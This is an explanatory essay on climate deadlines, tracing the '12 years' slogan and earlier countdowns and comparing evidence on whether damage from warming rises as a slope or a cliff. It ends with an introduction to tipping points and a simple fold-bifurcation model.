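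If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, the decision window always closes before the countdown ends, and the gap is half the length of the phase-out. A countdown therefore underestimates how long the budget will last if emissions are already falling, and it is longer than the time left to start cutting them.

### The "12 years" slogan

The *Guardian* reported the IPCC's findings on 8 October 2018 under the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". Asayama and colleagues trace the number to 2030, the earliest year in the IPCC's range for crossing 1.5°C. Other journalists used a different number, and a press summary by Carbon Brief (2018) includes a report that the world had "barely 10 years" to get climate change under control.

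The IPCC's report separately uses 2030 as a milestone for emissions. In modelled pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, CO2 emissions fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The budget sums above happen to give a similar period, 10 to 14 years. Someone who said "12 years" could have meant the time until the earliest likely crossing of 1.5°C, the time until the emissions milestone or the time left before the carbon budget ran out, and many people who repeated it probably didn't know which.

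The slogan spread quickly. Asayama and colleagues link the headlines to the Green New Deal proposal in the United States, the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience and the British parliament's climate emergency declaration. The headlines can't have started all of this, because Greta Thunberg had begun her school strike in Stockholm that August, but they gave the movements a number attributed to the IPCC. Even the president of the UN General Assembly repeated the claim, according to environmental law scholar Jesse Reynolds's Legal Planet essay *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020).

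Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist, was the lead author responsible for the part of the report on how close the world was to 1.5°C. In March 2019, he wrote in *The Green New Deal* (Allen, 2019) that he welcomed the new political interest but was uneasy about talk of an emergency and the idea that "the science dictates" a particular policy. A month later, he addressed *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019) to the striking teenagers, whom he supported.

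Allen thought the slogan was misleading whether it meant that chaos would arrive after 12 years or that people had 12 years to prevent it. On the first reading, he said that the best estimate for reaching 1.5°C was around 2040. Warming could reach that level by 2030 if it was already at 1.2°C and rising by 0.25°C per decade, but even then most people would not experience another quarter of a degree as Armageddon. He asked what the climate strikers would think when 2030 came. The IPCC, he said, had not drawn a boundary at 1.5°C "beyond which lie climate dragons".

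On the second reading, emissions had to fall to about half their level *by* 2030, so the cuts had to start at once, and even then success was not guaranteed. Missing that target would not mean it was too late to act, but it would leave a bigger problem to fix. Allen estimated that each year without cuts adds about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 that today's teenagers may have to remove from the air. At £200 per tonne, that would cost £8 trillion, roughly what the world was spending on energy. A growing bill has an advantage over a deadline because it gives people as much reason to act in 2031 as in 2029.

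Seven years later, human-induced warming is on course to reach 1.5°C around 2030, which is close to Allen's unlikely case. The headline writers therefore picked about the right year, though the evidence in 2018 pointed to a later one. This doesn't affect his other objection, which was about what happens at 1.5°C, not when warming reaches it.

One critic, writing on the blog Tax Research UK, found it bizarre that Allen did not consider tipping points, because money in a trust fund cannot put methane back into frozen ground. This is a good reason to worry about every further fraction of a degree, but it doesn't support 2030 as a deadline, because nobody had shown that a tipping point lies at the temperature the world would reach that year.

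### A record of climate deadlines

People were giving dates for climate disaster long before 2018. In June 1989 the Associated Press reported a warning about the year 2000 from Noel Brown, a regional director of the UN Environment Programme. Snopes later examined it in *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish If Global Warming Not Reversed* (2019). James Hansen, then head of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, gave the world about a decade in a London speech, *The Threat to the Planet* (Hansen, 2006). The New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, started a countdown with *One Hundred Months* (2008).

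In 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN climate secretariat during the Paris negotiations, published the essay "Three years to safeguard our climate" in *Nature* with several well-known scientists. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions included a date for the global peak in emissions. In April 2024 Simon Stiell, the secretariat's current head, gave a speech in London titled "Two years to save the world". Concordia University in Canada and the Mercator Research Institute in Germany put clocks that count down the carbon budget second by second on their websites.

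| Made in | What people claimed | Kind of deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Rising seas could wipe out entire nations unless people reversed global warming by 2000 | Decision window | Warming continued. No nation has vanished, but Brown gave no date for that |
| 2006 | Energy systems must change direction within about a decade, or the planet will pass a tipping point | Decision window, tied to a physical threshold | Emissions kept rising. Nothing observable marked the end of the decade |
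| 2008 | After 100 months, averting potentially irreversible climate change will no longer be likely | Physical threshold | Time ran out on 1 December 2016, with no visible change |
| 2017 | Emissions must begin to fall by 2020, or the Paris goals become almost unattainable | Decision window | Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, then rebounded |
| 2022 | In pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C, or to 2°C with immediate action, emissions peak before 2025 | Decision window | Fossil CO2 emissions reached a record in 2025 |
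| 2024 | The next two years are essential for saving the planet | Decision window | The two years ended in April 2026, with no sustained fall in emissions |
| Clocks | The carbon budget for 1.5°C runs out in so many years | Agreed limit | On the June 2026 budget, the 50 per cent clock reaches zero in early 2029 |

The 1989 warning is the one people most often misquote. Many readers took it to mean that countries would be under water by 2000, but Brown was describing what would happen later if the world failed to act by then. Snopes found no basis for the ten-year window in the UN studies he seems to have drawn on. The scientific projections of the time have held up much better. In 1990 the IPCC expected seas to rise by 0.66 metres by 2100 under high emissions, and in 2013 it expected 0.74 metres.

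Hansen's decade combined two claims. He wanted to keep further warming below 1°C, which he thought would require CO2 emissions to fall by about 25 per cent by mid-century and 75 per cent by 2100, along with cuts in methane and soot. Another decade of business as usual would rule out that gentle path. He also said that it would take the planet past a tipping point. According to Carbon Brief's *Hansen* (2011), he was thinking largely of an unstoppable loss of Arctic sea ice. The IPCC later concluded, with high confidence, that Arctic sea ice recovers within decades if temperatures come back down, so this part of the argument looks weak. (His speech put more weight on ice sheets and extinctions, where the losses are much harder to reverse.)

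The outcome Hansen wanted is still possible, but it would now take much faster cuts than he asked for in 2006. He put past warming at 0.8°C, so his limit was about 1.8°C in total. Adding 220 billion tonnes to the June 2026 budget for each extra tenth of a degree gives roughly 800 billion tonnes for that limit, or 19 years of current emissions. When Carbon Brief contacted him in 2011, Hansen called his choice of a decade "prescient" and warned that another ten years of rising emissions would leave no way to avoid calamities except implausible feats of geoengineering.

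The wording of the 100 months campaign became less careful as the claim spread. In its technical note, the New Economics Foundation wrote only that after 100 months it would no longer be "likely" that people could avert "potentially irreversible" change, but its slogan was "100 months to save our climate". At the halfway point, 50 politicians, think-tank representatives and campaigners signed an open letter which, according to Carbon Brief's *Can we estimate the tipping point into irreversible climate change?* (2012), predicted that emissions would push the earth past a critical threshold into uncontrollable climate change. When the 100 months ran out, Hulme asked in *Deadline-ism* (2016) whether people had averted the disaster, how anybody would know, and, if it was too late, what it was too late for. These questions can't be answered well, because the campaign named no event that anyone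 could look for.

The *Nature* essay of 2017 is much easier to check, because it came with targets for 2020. Legal Planet compared them with the latest figures when the three years were up:

- Renewables were to supply at least 30 per cent of the world's electricity. They supplied 26.4 per cent in 2019.
- Electric vehicles were to make up at least 15 per cent of new car sales. They made up 2.6 per cent in 2019.
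- Nobody was to approve new coal plants after 2020. The world added 68 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2019, with many more plants on the way.
- Climate finance was to reach $1 trillion a year. It was $546 billion in 2018.

Reynolds concluded that the world had met none of the specific targets and was not on track to meet any. He also noted that Figueres and her co-authors had worded the consequences carefully. They wrote that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable", and did not tie any definite outcome to missing a target. Such wording protects a warning from being proved wrong, but leaves readers unsure what to conclude when the date passes.

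### The case against deadlines, and the replies

Asayama, Hulme and three other social scientists published their critique of countdown clocks in 2019, at the height of the "12 years" slogan. They think the clocks suggest an illusory "cliff-edge" after which the world heads for inevitable collapse, whereas they expect the effects of climate change to be mostly intermittent, slow and gradual. In *Is it too late (to stop dangerous climate change)?*, Hulme (2019) introduced nine essays on that question by asking what "too late" could mean, and for whom. The table above supports the critique of countdown clocks, because every deadline in it has passed or soon will, and in each case people can still influence outcomes.

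They also warned that a missed deadline invites people to say that scientists are crying wolf. Critics were still using the 1989 warning this way more than 30 years later. When the IPCC released a new report in March 2023, Cowboy State Daily's *United Nations Warns Of Imminent Climate Change Disaster* (2023) told readers in Wyoming that it was the same story as a generation earlier. In September 2025, Donald Trump cited the 1989 warning at the United Nations as a prediction that whole nations would vanish within a decade, as Samaa TV (2025) reported. The Associated Press, whose 1989 article had publicized the warning, published a fact check of the speech, *AP's director of climate news breaks down Trump's remarks at the UN* (The Independent, 2025), which found several of his claims about climate change false or misleading.

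Trump's version removes the condition from Brown's sentence and moves the disaster earlier, to 2000. More careful wording would probably not have prevented this, since people remember the date and forget the rest. These examples come from people who already dismissed climate warnings, so they show that old deadlines are useful to opponents, but they don't show that anyone has stopped trusting climate scientists. Experiments on audiences provide better evidence about loss of trust.

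The blog HotWhopper (2019) defended deadlines within days of the critique. It argued that planning takes time, building takes longer, and a goal without a date is incomplete. It also pointed out that people often miss a deadline and still finish the job a little late, whereas without a deadline they may never finish. This is a good defence of dates that people set for themselves, such as net zero by 2050. It works less well for a "point of no return", because someone who believes that the climate is past saving has no reason to finish the job late.

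A better reply to the cry-wolf charge is that many of these deadlines were claims about emissions pathways, and those pathways are no longer available. The campaign network CAN Europe (2021) summarised the IPCC's 2018 report as showing that 1.5°C would be out of reach if countries did no more by 2030 than they had then pledged. That claim was conditional and concerned one limit, and events have borne it out. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* calculates that stopping warming at around 1.5°C would now mean cutting CO2 emissions by 6 billion tonnes every year, about a seventh of the current total, and reaching net zero by 2032. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer, since the remaining budget of 130 billion tonnes would last three years at current emissions, or six years if emissions fell steadily to zero.

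In 2018, reaching net zero around 2050 corresponded to 1.5°C of warming. On Climate Change Tracker's figures, steady cuts to net zero in 2050 now correspond to about 1.7°C. Some of that difference comes from higher estimates of past warming, but much of it comes from eight years in which emissions did not fall.

The date by which emissions had to peak has also moved. In 2011 Carbon Brief said the IPCC had called for emissions to turn from growth to rapid decline by 2015. The 2017 essay by Figueres and her colleagues put the peak at 2020, and the IPCC's 2022 report put it at 2025. A later peak requires steeper cuts afterwards, more removal of CO2, or a higher temperature limit. Headlines about the peak rarely mention these conditions, so to a casual reader the changing dates look like one failed prediction repeated every five years. The 2017 essay was roughly right about 1.5°C but too pessimistic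 about 2°C. The remaining budget for a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 2°C still allows about 25 years of current emissions.

Asayama and colleagues' third worry is that a countdown reduces climate policy to a single number, so governments can favour whatever "hits the numbers" and neglect whether it is fair or sustainable. For example, some of the IPCC's 2018 pathways convert up to 6 million square kilometres of land to energy crops, an area nearly twice the size of India. The IPCC warned that this would pose profound challenges for food, housing and biodiversity, but judged only by a carbon clock, such a plan looks as good as one that insulates houses. However, a government can set a deadline for its emissions and still reject some ways of meeting it.

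The last danger they describe is political. A call for emergency "action" does not specify the action, so others can use it to justify solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) or more authoritarian government. Bennett School of Public Policy (2021) gives examples of writers who did so, including James Lovelock, who wanted to suspend democracy to fight a war on emissions. His book came out in 2009, nine years before the "12 years" headline, so the headline could not have influenced it, and a few books are weak evidence of what governments will do. The risk seems real but less well documented than the cry-wolf reaction.

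### Whether the date receded

The expected date for reaching 1.5°C has mostly moved closer. If climate deadlines were only false alarms, it should have kept moving later. The table below gives the date from each method, using emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year and a budget that gives a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C.

| Estimate from | Warming reaches 1.5°C | Carbon budget runs out |
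|---|---|---|
| 2018 | around 2040 | late 2031 |
| 2021 | early 2030s | late 2031 |
| 2026 | around 2030 | early 2029 |

The first date in the table comes from the IPCC's FAQ on its 2018 report. The second comes from its 2021 report. Some of the scientists who worked on that report explained in The New Daily (2021) that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C in the early 2030s under every emissions scenario they had examined. An analysis in the Bangkok Tribune attributes the change since 2018 partly to corrected temperature records and partly to the 2018 method, which simply extended a warming trend of 0.2°C per decade that was too low.

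A rough calculation separates these causes. Warming of 1.0°C in 2017, rising by 0.2°C per decade, would have reached 1.16°C by 2025. The current estimate for 2025 is 1.37°C, which is 0.21°C higher. About half of that gap comes from the later upward revision of the 2017 figure, and the rest from warming faster than the IPCC had assumed. The central estimate left about 22 years before the crossing in 2018 and leaves about four in 2026, a drop of about 18 years in eight years.

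The budget date has moved less, and not always in the same direction. Lamboll and colleagues' 2023 estimate brought it forward to the end of 2028, and the *Indicators* release of June 2025 brought it forward again, to early 2028. A year later, revised temperature estimates pushed it later, to early 2029. That extra year did not come from emissions cuts, and it gives people no more time to change their power plants.

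## How damage grows with warming: slope or cliff

The date when warming reaches 1.5°C matters far more if much worse harm begins at that temperature. In 2023, US President Joe Biden said that if the temperature rises above 1.5°C, "That whole generation is damned" (Reason, 2023). Many climate scientists disagree and think that harm grows gradually with warming rather than jumping at 1.5°C.

Economists call such a curve a damage function. It gives the total harm at each level of warming, usually as a percentage of world economic output. The slope is the marginal damage, the extra harm from one more tonne of CO2 or one more fraction of a degree. Someone deciding whether to cut emissions needs to know the slope more than the total, because people can still avoid further harm but can't undo most of the harm already done.

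### A square and a step

Suppose damage grows with the square of warming, so that D = aT², where D is the damage, T is the warming and a is a constant. The slope of this curve is 2aT, so marginal damage rises in proportion to the warming so far, with no jump at 1.5°C. Since each tonne of CO2 causes about the same warming, the next tonne does about 14 per cent more damage at 1.6°C than at 1.4°C (1.6 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.14), and twice as much at 3°C as at 1.5°C.

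Now suppose that damage is a step. Warming below 1.5°C does no harm, crossing 1.5°C does a fixed amount of harm all at once, and further warming adds none. A tonne emitted at 1.4°C then does harm only if it helps push warming past 1.5°C, and a tonne emitted at 1.6°C does none. Stopping at 1.49°C would be a complete success, and once the world had reached 1.51°C, the only reason to cut emissions would be the hope of getting back below 1.5°C.

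Calling life after 1.5°C "too late" makes sense only if the real damage curve is close to a step, though few people would defend a pure step. The square relationship between warming and damage is also just a convenient assumption, which Nordhaus made in his later economic models.

### Heat, rain and drought

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2021 compares weather extremes at four levels of warming with those of 1850–1900. Each frequency in this table is the number of times an event happens in a period in which it used to happen once.

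| Extreme, averaged over land | 1°C | 1.5°C | 2°C | 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once-in-10-years hot day: extra heat | 1.2°C | 1.9°C | 2.6°C | 5.1°C |
| Once-in-10-years hot day: frequency | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Once-in-50-years hot day: frequency | 4.8 | 8.6 | 13.9 | 39.2 |
| Once-in-10-years downpour: extra rain | 6.7% | 10.5% | 14.0% | 30.2% |
| Once-in-10-years downpour: frequency | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
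| Once-in-10-years drought, in drying regions: frequency | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 |

The severity of these events rises steadily. The hottest days warm by about 0.7°C for each half degree of global warming between 1°C and 2°C, and the heaviest downpours grow by about 7 per cent per degree, which is roughly how much more water warmer air can hold.

The number of extreme hot days rises faster. The first degree of warming added 3.8 occurrences of the once-in-50-years hot day, or 1.9 per half degree. The next half degree adds 3.8, and the half degree after that adds 5.3. This happens because most days are near the average temperature and very few are extreme. As the whole range of temperatures shifts upwards, less unusual days start to reach temperatures that only the rarest days used to reach, so each further shift adds more extreme days than the last. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues describe the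 same pattern in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, using a different definition of a very hot day. Such days become about six times as common with 1°C of warming and more than 20 times as common with 2°C.

These numbers grow roughly with the square of the warming. Beyond the one event that would have happened anyway, the once-in-50-years hot day occurs 3.8 extra times at 1°C, 7.6 at 1.5°C and 12.9 at 2°C. Starting from the same 3.8, growth in proportion to warming would give 5.7 and 7.6 at the two higher levels, and growth with its square would give 8.6 and 15.2. A step at 1.5°C would produce an unusually large increase in the half degree just before or just after it, and no row of the table has one.

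The IPCC's chart leaves out 3°C, but a straight line between its figures for 2°C and 4°C gives about 27 occurrences of the once-in-50-years hot day and about 22 per cent more rain in the heaviest downpours. Some counts also approach their maximum. At 4°C, the old once-in-a-decade hot day comes almost every year, so it can't become much more frequent, though it can still become hotter.

These are all central estimates, and some have wide ranges. At 1.5°C, the range for the once-in-50-years hot day is 4.3 to 10.7 occurrences, and the range for drought includes no change. Observations also show the trend. Forster and colleagues report that the number of days with marine heatwaves more than tripled between 1991 and 2025.

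The damage from hotter days and heavier rain also depends on who is exposed and how well they have prepared, which probably makes damage rise more steeply with warming. Knutti and colleagues point out that moderate storms, floods and droughts tend to do little damage and larger ones much more, partly because drains, crops and human bodies can each withstand only so much. They expect most globally averaged changes in the physical climate to stay roughly proportional to warming below 4°C, but not the impacts on people and nature.

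### What another half degree does

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they asked the IPCC to study 1.5°C of warming. The IPCC's 2018 report compared this with 2°C. Most of the figures below come from the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2018). The coral estimates are also the IPCC's, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Coral reefs face collapse as climate heats up, scientists warn*.

| Effect | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
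|---|---|---|
| Extra heat on extreme hot days in mid-latitudes | up to about 3°C | up to about 4°C |
| Sea-level rise by 2100, compared with 1986–2005 | 0.26 to 0.77 m | about 0.1 m more |
| Insect species that lose over half their range | 6% | 18% |
| Plant species that lose over half their range | 8% | 16% |
| Vertebrate species that lose over half their range | 4% | 8% |
| Summers without Arctic sea ice | one per century | at least one per decade |
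| Coral reefs lost | 70 to 90% | 99% |

A harm that grew with the square of warming would be 78 per cent greater at 2°C than at 1.5°C. The figures for plants and vertebrates double and the figure for insects triples, so these losses grow faster than the square of warming. The IPCC also expected about 4 per cent of the world's land to change from one type of ecosystem to another at 1°C, and 13 per cent at 2°C. It put the area at risk at 1.5°C at about half the 2°C figure, or roughly 6.5 per cent, so warming from 1.5°C to 2°C adds more land to the total than warming from 1°C to 1.5°C.

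The contrast for Arctic sea ice now looks overstated, because the estimate of one ice-free summer per century at 1.5°C seems optimistic. In 2021 the IPCC judged that the Arctic Ocean would probably be practically free of ice in at least one September before 2050, even in its lowest-emissions scenario, where warming peaks at around 1.6°C.

Sea level rises more steadily with warming, at least over this century. The half degree between 1.5°C and 2°C adds 0.1 metre by 2100, with a range of 0.04 to 0.16. If nobody adapted, this would expose up to 10 million more people to the risks of higher seas, based on the 2010 population. The range of projected rise at 1.5°C is about five times as wide as the difference between the two temperatures, so uncertainty about how seas respond matters more than the half degree to a planner building a sea wall for 2100. Seas keep rising after 2100 at either temperature,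 and the gap could become much larger if the ice sheets become unstable.

Coral follows a different curve from the rest. If 70 to 90 per cent of reefs die by 1.5°C and 99 per cent by 2°C, most of the loss comes before 1.5°C, and almost no reefs remain to be lost above 2°C. Dixon and colleagues, cited by the World Economic Forum (2022), found that only 0.2 per cent of the places where reefs still have some refuge from heat would remain refuges at 1.5°C, and none would at 2°C. *World Has No Realistic Path to Meet 1.5ºC Warming Target* (Anderson, 2026) describes a September report by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which found that more than 80 per cent of tropical reefs bleached between 2023 and 2025. UNEP gives warm-water corals a "low possibility" of surviving the century under any scenario.

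For coral, then, avoiding a tenth of a degree of warming now is worth much more than avoiding a tenth after 2°C. Scimex's *Budgeting for climate change* summarises a 2015 commentary in which Katharine Ricke and colleagues argued that early emissions cuts matter most for any harm that rises quickly at low levels of warming and then levels off. But when a harm keeps accelerating, each tenth of a degree matters more as the world warms.

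### Places that reach a limit

Damage can rise smoothly worldwide but abruptly in particular places. A low island floods when sea level, tide and waves together exceed the height of its shore. If the sea rises a few centimetres, smaller tides and storms can flood it, so floods become more frequent, for the same reason that a small shift in temperature produces many more record hot days. UNEP projects that 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 will double flooding across the Indian Ocean and tropical Pacific. Floods also carry salt into the fresh water used for drinking and crops. At some point people can no longer live there, and after the community has left, further sea-level rise makes no difference to it.

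According to UNEP, "the collapse of habitability has already begun" for small island states, with human-induced warming at nearly 1.4°C, so the relevant limit for some communities may be below 1.5°C. Other limits are higher. The Climateworks Centre, an Australian climate policy organisation, says that yields would probably fall on many farms at 1.6°C or more, and that 1.7°C would probably bring more days with dangerous combinations of heat and humidity.

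Even with these local cliffs, global damage can rise steadily. Suppose a thousand communities each suffer no harm until warming reaches their own limit, then lose everything. If their limits are spread evenly between 1°C and 3°C, every tenth of a degree ruins another 50 communities, and the global total rises in a straight line. The total would jump at 1.5°C only if a large share of the communities had their limit there. Reefs come closest to this, because corals around the world have a similar tolerance for heat, but their losses are still spread over a range of temperatures.

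So "a matter of degree" describes the world as a whole fairly well, but not an atoll. The phrase also understates the damage once warming passes a local limit, because adaptation stops helping. Knutti and colleagues note that the risks are much higher at 4°C than at 2°C, but that adaptation can't reduce them by much more than it can at 2°C.

### What the economic estimates add

Economists' estimates of the total harm differ widely. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published an unusually high estimate in *Nature*. They used about four decades of data from some 1,600 regions to estimate how changes in temperature and rainfall affect economic growth, then used the results to project future losses. They found that climate change would reduce incomes by 19 per cent within 26 years, at a cost of $38 trillion a year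 by 2049.

A network of central banks and financial supervisors used the study to update its scenarios of economic damage, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang noticed that the paper's method projected a loss of 62 per cent of world output by 2100, roughly three times the loss projected by similar earlier studies. They traced most of the difference to faulty data for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999, and without Uzbekistan the projected loss fell to 23 per cent (Woodward and Ballard, 2025, *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*).

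One country could have so much influence because effects on growth compound. A 62 per cent loss over 75 years corresponds to annual growth about 1.3 percentage points lower, and a 23 per cent loss to annual growth about 0.35 points lower. An error of less than one point in the estimated effect on annual growth can therefore turn one figure into the other.

The other critique came from Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and the Potsdam Institute. He argued that the paper's results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction for correlation between regions. Neighbouring regions often have good and bad years together, as do distant regions in the same economic zone, so treating them as separate pieces of evidence makes a result look more certain than it is.

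Kotz, Levermann and Wenz broadly accepted the criticisms. They corrected the data and changed their method, which lowered the estimated loss after 26 years from 19 to 17 per cent and widened the range of uncertainty. *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored many strong correlations between distant regions. The authors replied that these correlations weaken with distance.

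The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says the authors will submit a new version for peer review. It maintains that damage up to mid-century is substantial, exceeds the cost of cutting emissions and falls most heavily on poor regions that have emitted little. The retraction removes one high estimate, but the critics' recalculation still shows a loss of almost a quarter of world output by 2100, in line with the earlier studies.

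The argument about Uzbekistan concerns the height of the curve. If damage grows with the square of warming, lowering the whole curve by two-thirds reduces the constant a, but the next tonne still does 14 per cent more harm at 1.6°C than at 1.4°C. The height matters a great deal for deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions, but it doesn't affect whether the curve has a cliff.

If Schötz is right that the data can't reliably distinguish the damage from zero, they can't show how quickly it accelerates either. Studies of this kind also rely on decades when human-induced warming was below 1.5°C, so they could not easily detect a sudden change above that level. They neither support a cliff at 1.5°C nor rule one out. The physical and ecological figures are better evidence about the shape of the curve, and they suggest a slope that gets steeper.

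### "A matter of degrees"

Shortly after the "12 years" headlines of 2018, Kate Marvel, a climate scientist at Columbia University and NASA, called the slogan "well-meaning nonsense" in Scientific American's *Thinking about Climate on a Dark, Dismal Morning*. She wrote, "Climate change isn’t a cliff we fall off, but a slope we slide down." She didn't find this comforting. She expected most coral reefs to die, and thought people should turn around before arguing about how far back up the slope they could get.

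Zeke Hausfather, who studies temperature records and climate models, says in Climate Foresight's *Zeke Hausfather*, "Climate change is ultimately a matter of degrees rather than thresholds." He thinks people can survive and to some extent thrive at 1.6, 1.7 or 1.8°C, especially if they also deal with problems such as inequality. But he wants emissions to fall as fast as possible, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond, and staying close to 1.5°C reduces the risk of a very bad surprise.

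Mike Hulme also rejects the idea of a cliff, but draws a different lesson. He told Grist, "There’s no ‘cliff edge’ that emerges from any of the scientific analyses" of these limits. He calls climate change "an incremental risk", unlike the asteroid in the film *Don't Look Up*, and thinks people should weigh it against other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. He would drop the deadlines and concentrate on replacing fossil fuels and on sustainable development.

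Knutti and colleagues, writing just before the Paris conference, found "little evidence so far for a globally aggregated threshold", though they accepted that some local systems have clear ones. They described the 2°C target as a compromise between what is possible and what is desirable. Since the first steps towards 1.5°C and 2°C are much the same, they thought governments should spend less effort on choosing a temperature limit and more on working out how to start cutting emissions.

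Campaigners and officials usually express this view in a slogan, such as "Every fraction of a degree of warming matters" in the United Nations' *1.5°C*. The argument is that harm rises with warming both below and above 1.5°C, and that every tonne of CO2 adds to warming and so to the harm. The Climateworks Centre says that 1.51°C is better than 1.52°C.

NRDC's *1.5 Degrees of Global Warming*, drawing on the IPCC's 2018 report, says that warming of 2°C instead of 1.5°C could expose up to 420 million more people to frequent extreme heatwaves. If this increase were spread evenly over the half degree, each 0.01°C would account for about 8 million of them, and a year of emissions at the current rate, which adds about 0.02°C, would account for about 17 million.

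The slogan doesn't imply that all fractions of a degree matter equally, or that avoiding one is worth any sacrifice. Someone who wants to delay action can also agree with it and add that one more fraction won't be a disaster.

An essay on Legal Planet (2024) compares the severity of climate impacts to a skateboard ramp, which gets steeper with every step. The essay also objects to the cliff metaphor on moral grounds, because it suggests that everything below 1.5°C is fine, although fires and floods are already catastrophic for the people they hit, and that nothing is worth doing after 1.5°C. If damage grows like the ramp, each tonne of emissions cut does more good after 1.5°C than before it.

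### Why a limit may still be worth defending

Governments may still have been right to agree on a number. Most countries get only a small share of the benefit from their own emissions cuts, so they want to know that others are cutting too. A goal of "as little warming as possible" gives them nothing to measure each other against. With an agreed temperature limit, they can calculate a carbon budget and see how far everyone's combined pledges fall short of meeting it.

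The limit also has to be simple enough to negotiate. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Controlled implosion of fossil industries and explosive renewables development* presents Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann's 2016 case that every delegation in Paris could argue for the temperature limit it preferred. That would have been hard to imagine with a limit on ocean heat content, for example. Despite their criticisms, Knutti and colleagues also think the 2°C target is useful as a "focal point" and compare it to agreeing on one speed limit for all roads.

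The argument from justice starts from the fact that a global damage curve measured in money gives little weight to places with small economies. If the sea made an atoll state uninhabitable, world output would hardly change. Knutti and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable to take a global average, "accepting that half will live dangerously". Someone who thinks it isn't can accept that the global curve is smooth and still want a limit that protects the people who reach their own cliff first.

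This doesn't single out 1.5°C. Knutti and colleagues point out that the world has probably already passed any limit that would protect everyone, and UNEP's finding about the islands supports them.

The argument from justice has one advantage over the argument from a cliff, because it still applies after warming passes the limit. Rogelj (2024) calls limiting warming a matter of social justice and human rights, and says that exceeding 1.5°C does not change governments' obligations under the Paris Agreement. He expects claims for compensation to grow as avoidable damage increases.

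Schleussner et al. (2023) accept that the world "would not fall off a cliff" at 1.5°C, but they give another reason to defend that limit. They say the likelihood of reaching tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, rises exponentially above it. Figures for heat, rain and species can't confirm or refute that claim, because it concerns parts of the climate system that may not change gradually.

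## Climate tipping points: how they work and what the evidence shows

A tipping point is a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Once an ice sheet or a forest has passed one, it can keep changing even if warming stops. Tipping points are therefore the best candidates for climate deadlines that are physical rather than negotiated, but such a deadline is useful only if someone can work out where the threshold is.

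Kopp and colleagues trace the term "tipping point" to studies of how American neighbourhoods changed from mostly white to mostly Black once their non-white population passed a certain level. Climate scientists later adopted it for thresholds linked to what they had called abrupt climate change. According to the review *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, ice cores and seabed sediments had shown that the climate had repeatedly changed fast and by a large amount. The geochemist Wallace Broecker suggested that shifts in the Atlantic's circulation could cause such jumps. In *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (2008), Tim Lenton and colleagues defined a tipping point as a threshold at which a tiny disturbance can change the state or development of a whole system. They listed nine systems that people might push past a tipping point this century. As Kopp and colleagues point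 out, Lenton's team acknowledged that few tipping points had been convincingly established, and justified their review partly by political demand for temperature targets.

Most later work starts from *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022), which reassessed that list. The revised list has 16 entries and no longer includes Arctic summer sea ice, El Niño or the Indian monsoon, because the evidence that they have a threshold proved too weak.

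### How a system tips

The Greenland ice sheet is so thick that its surface lies high up, where the air is cold. As the surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster, which lowers it further.

Whether a feedback like this runs away depends on its strength. Suppose each round of melting causes another round half as large. The rounds add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2, so the feedback at most doubles the original melting. If each round causes another at least as large, the total keeps growing until the ice is gone or something else stops it. Most climate feedbacks are of the first kind. At a tipping point, a feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself.

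A short equation shows what happens then:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

The variable x is the state of the system, which is intact near −1 and collapsed near +1. The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes, and r is the push from warming. The term +x is the self-amplifying feedback, which pushes x further from zero in whichever direction it has already moved. The term −x³ opposes that feedback and outweighs it when x is far from zero.

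The system rests wherever the right-hand side equals zero. On a graph with r along the bottom and x up the side, these resting points form an S-shaped curve. The lower arm, the intact state, rises gently from the left until r reaches 0.385, where the curve folds back to the left. At r = −0.385 it folds again and becomes the upper arm, the collapsed state. Between the two folds, the system has two stable states for the same amount of warming. The stretch of curve between the arms is unstable, like a ball on a hilltop. A knock would have to push x past this stretch to send the system from one state to the other.

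The intact system starts at x = −1 when r = 0, and the push then increases slowly. By r = 0.3, more than three-quarters of the way to the fold, x has only moved to −0.79. Just past 0.385 the intact state no longer exists, and x climbs to about 1.15. Lowering r back to 0.3 leaves x at 1.13, and lowering it to 0 leaves x at 1. The system becomes intact again only if r falls below −0.385.

*Tipping Elements*, a web page of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), compares this to a vase on a slowly tilting table. At first nothing happens. Then the slightest vibration knocks the vase over, and levelling the table afterwards doesn't stand it up again.

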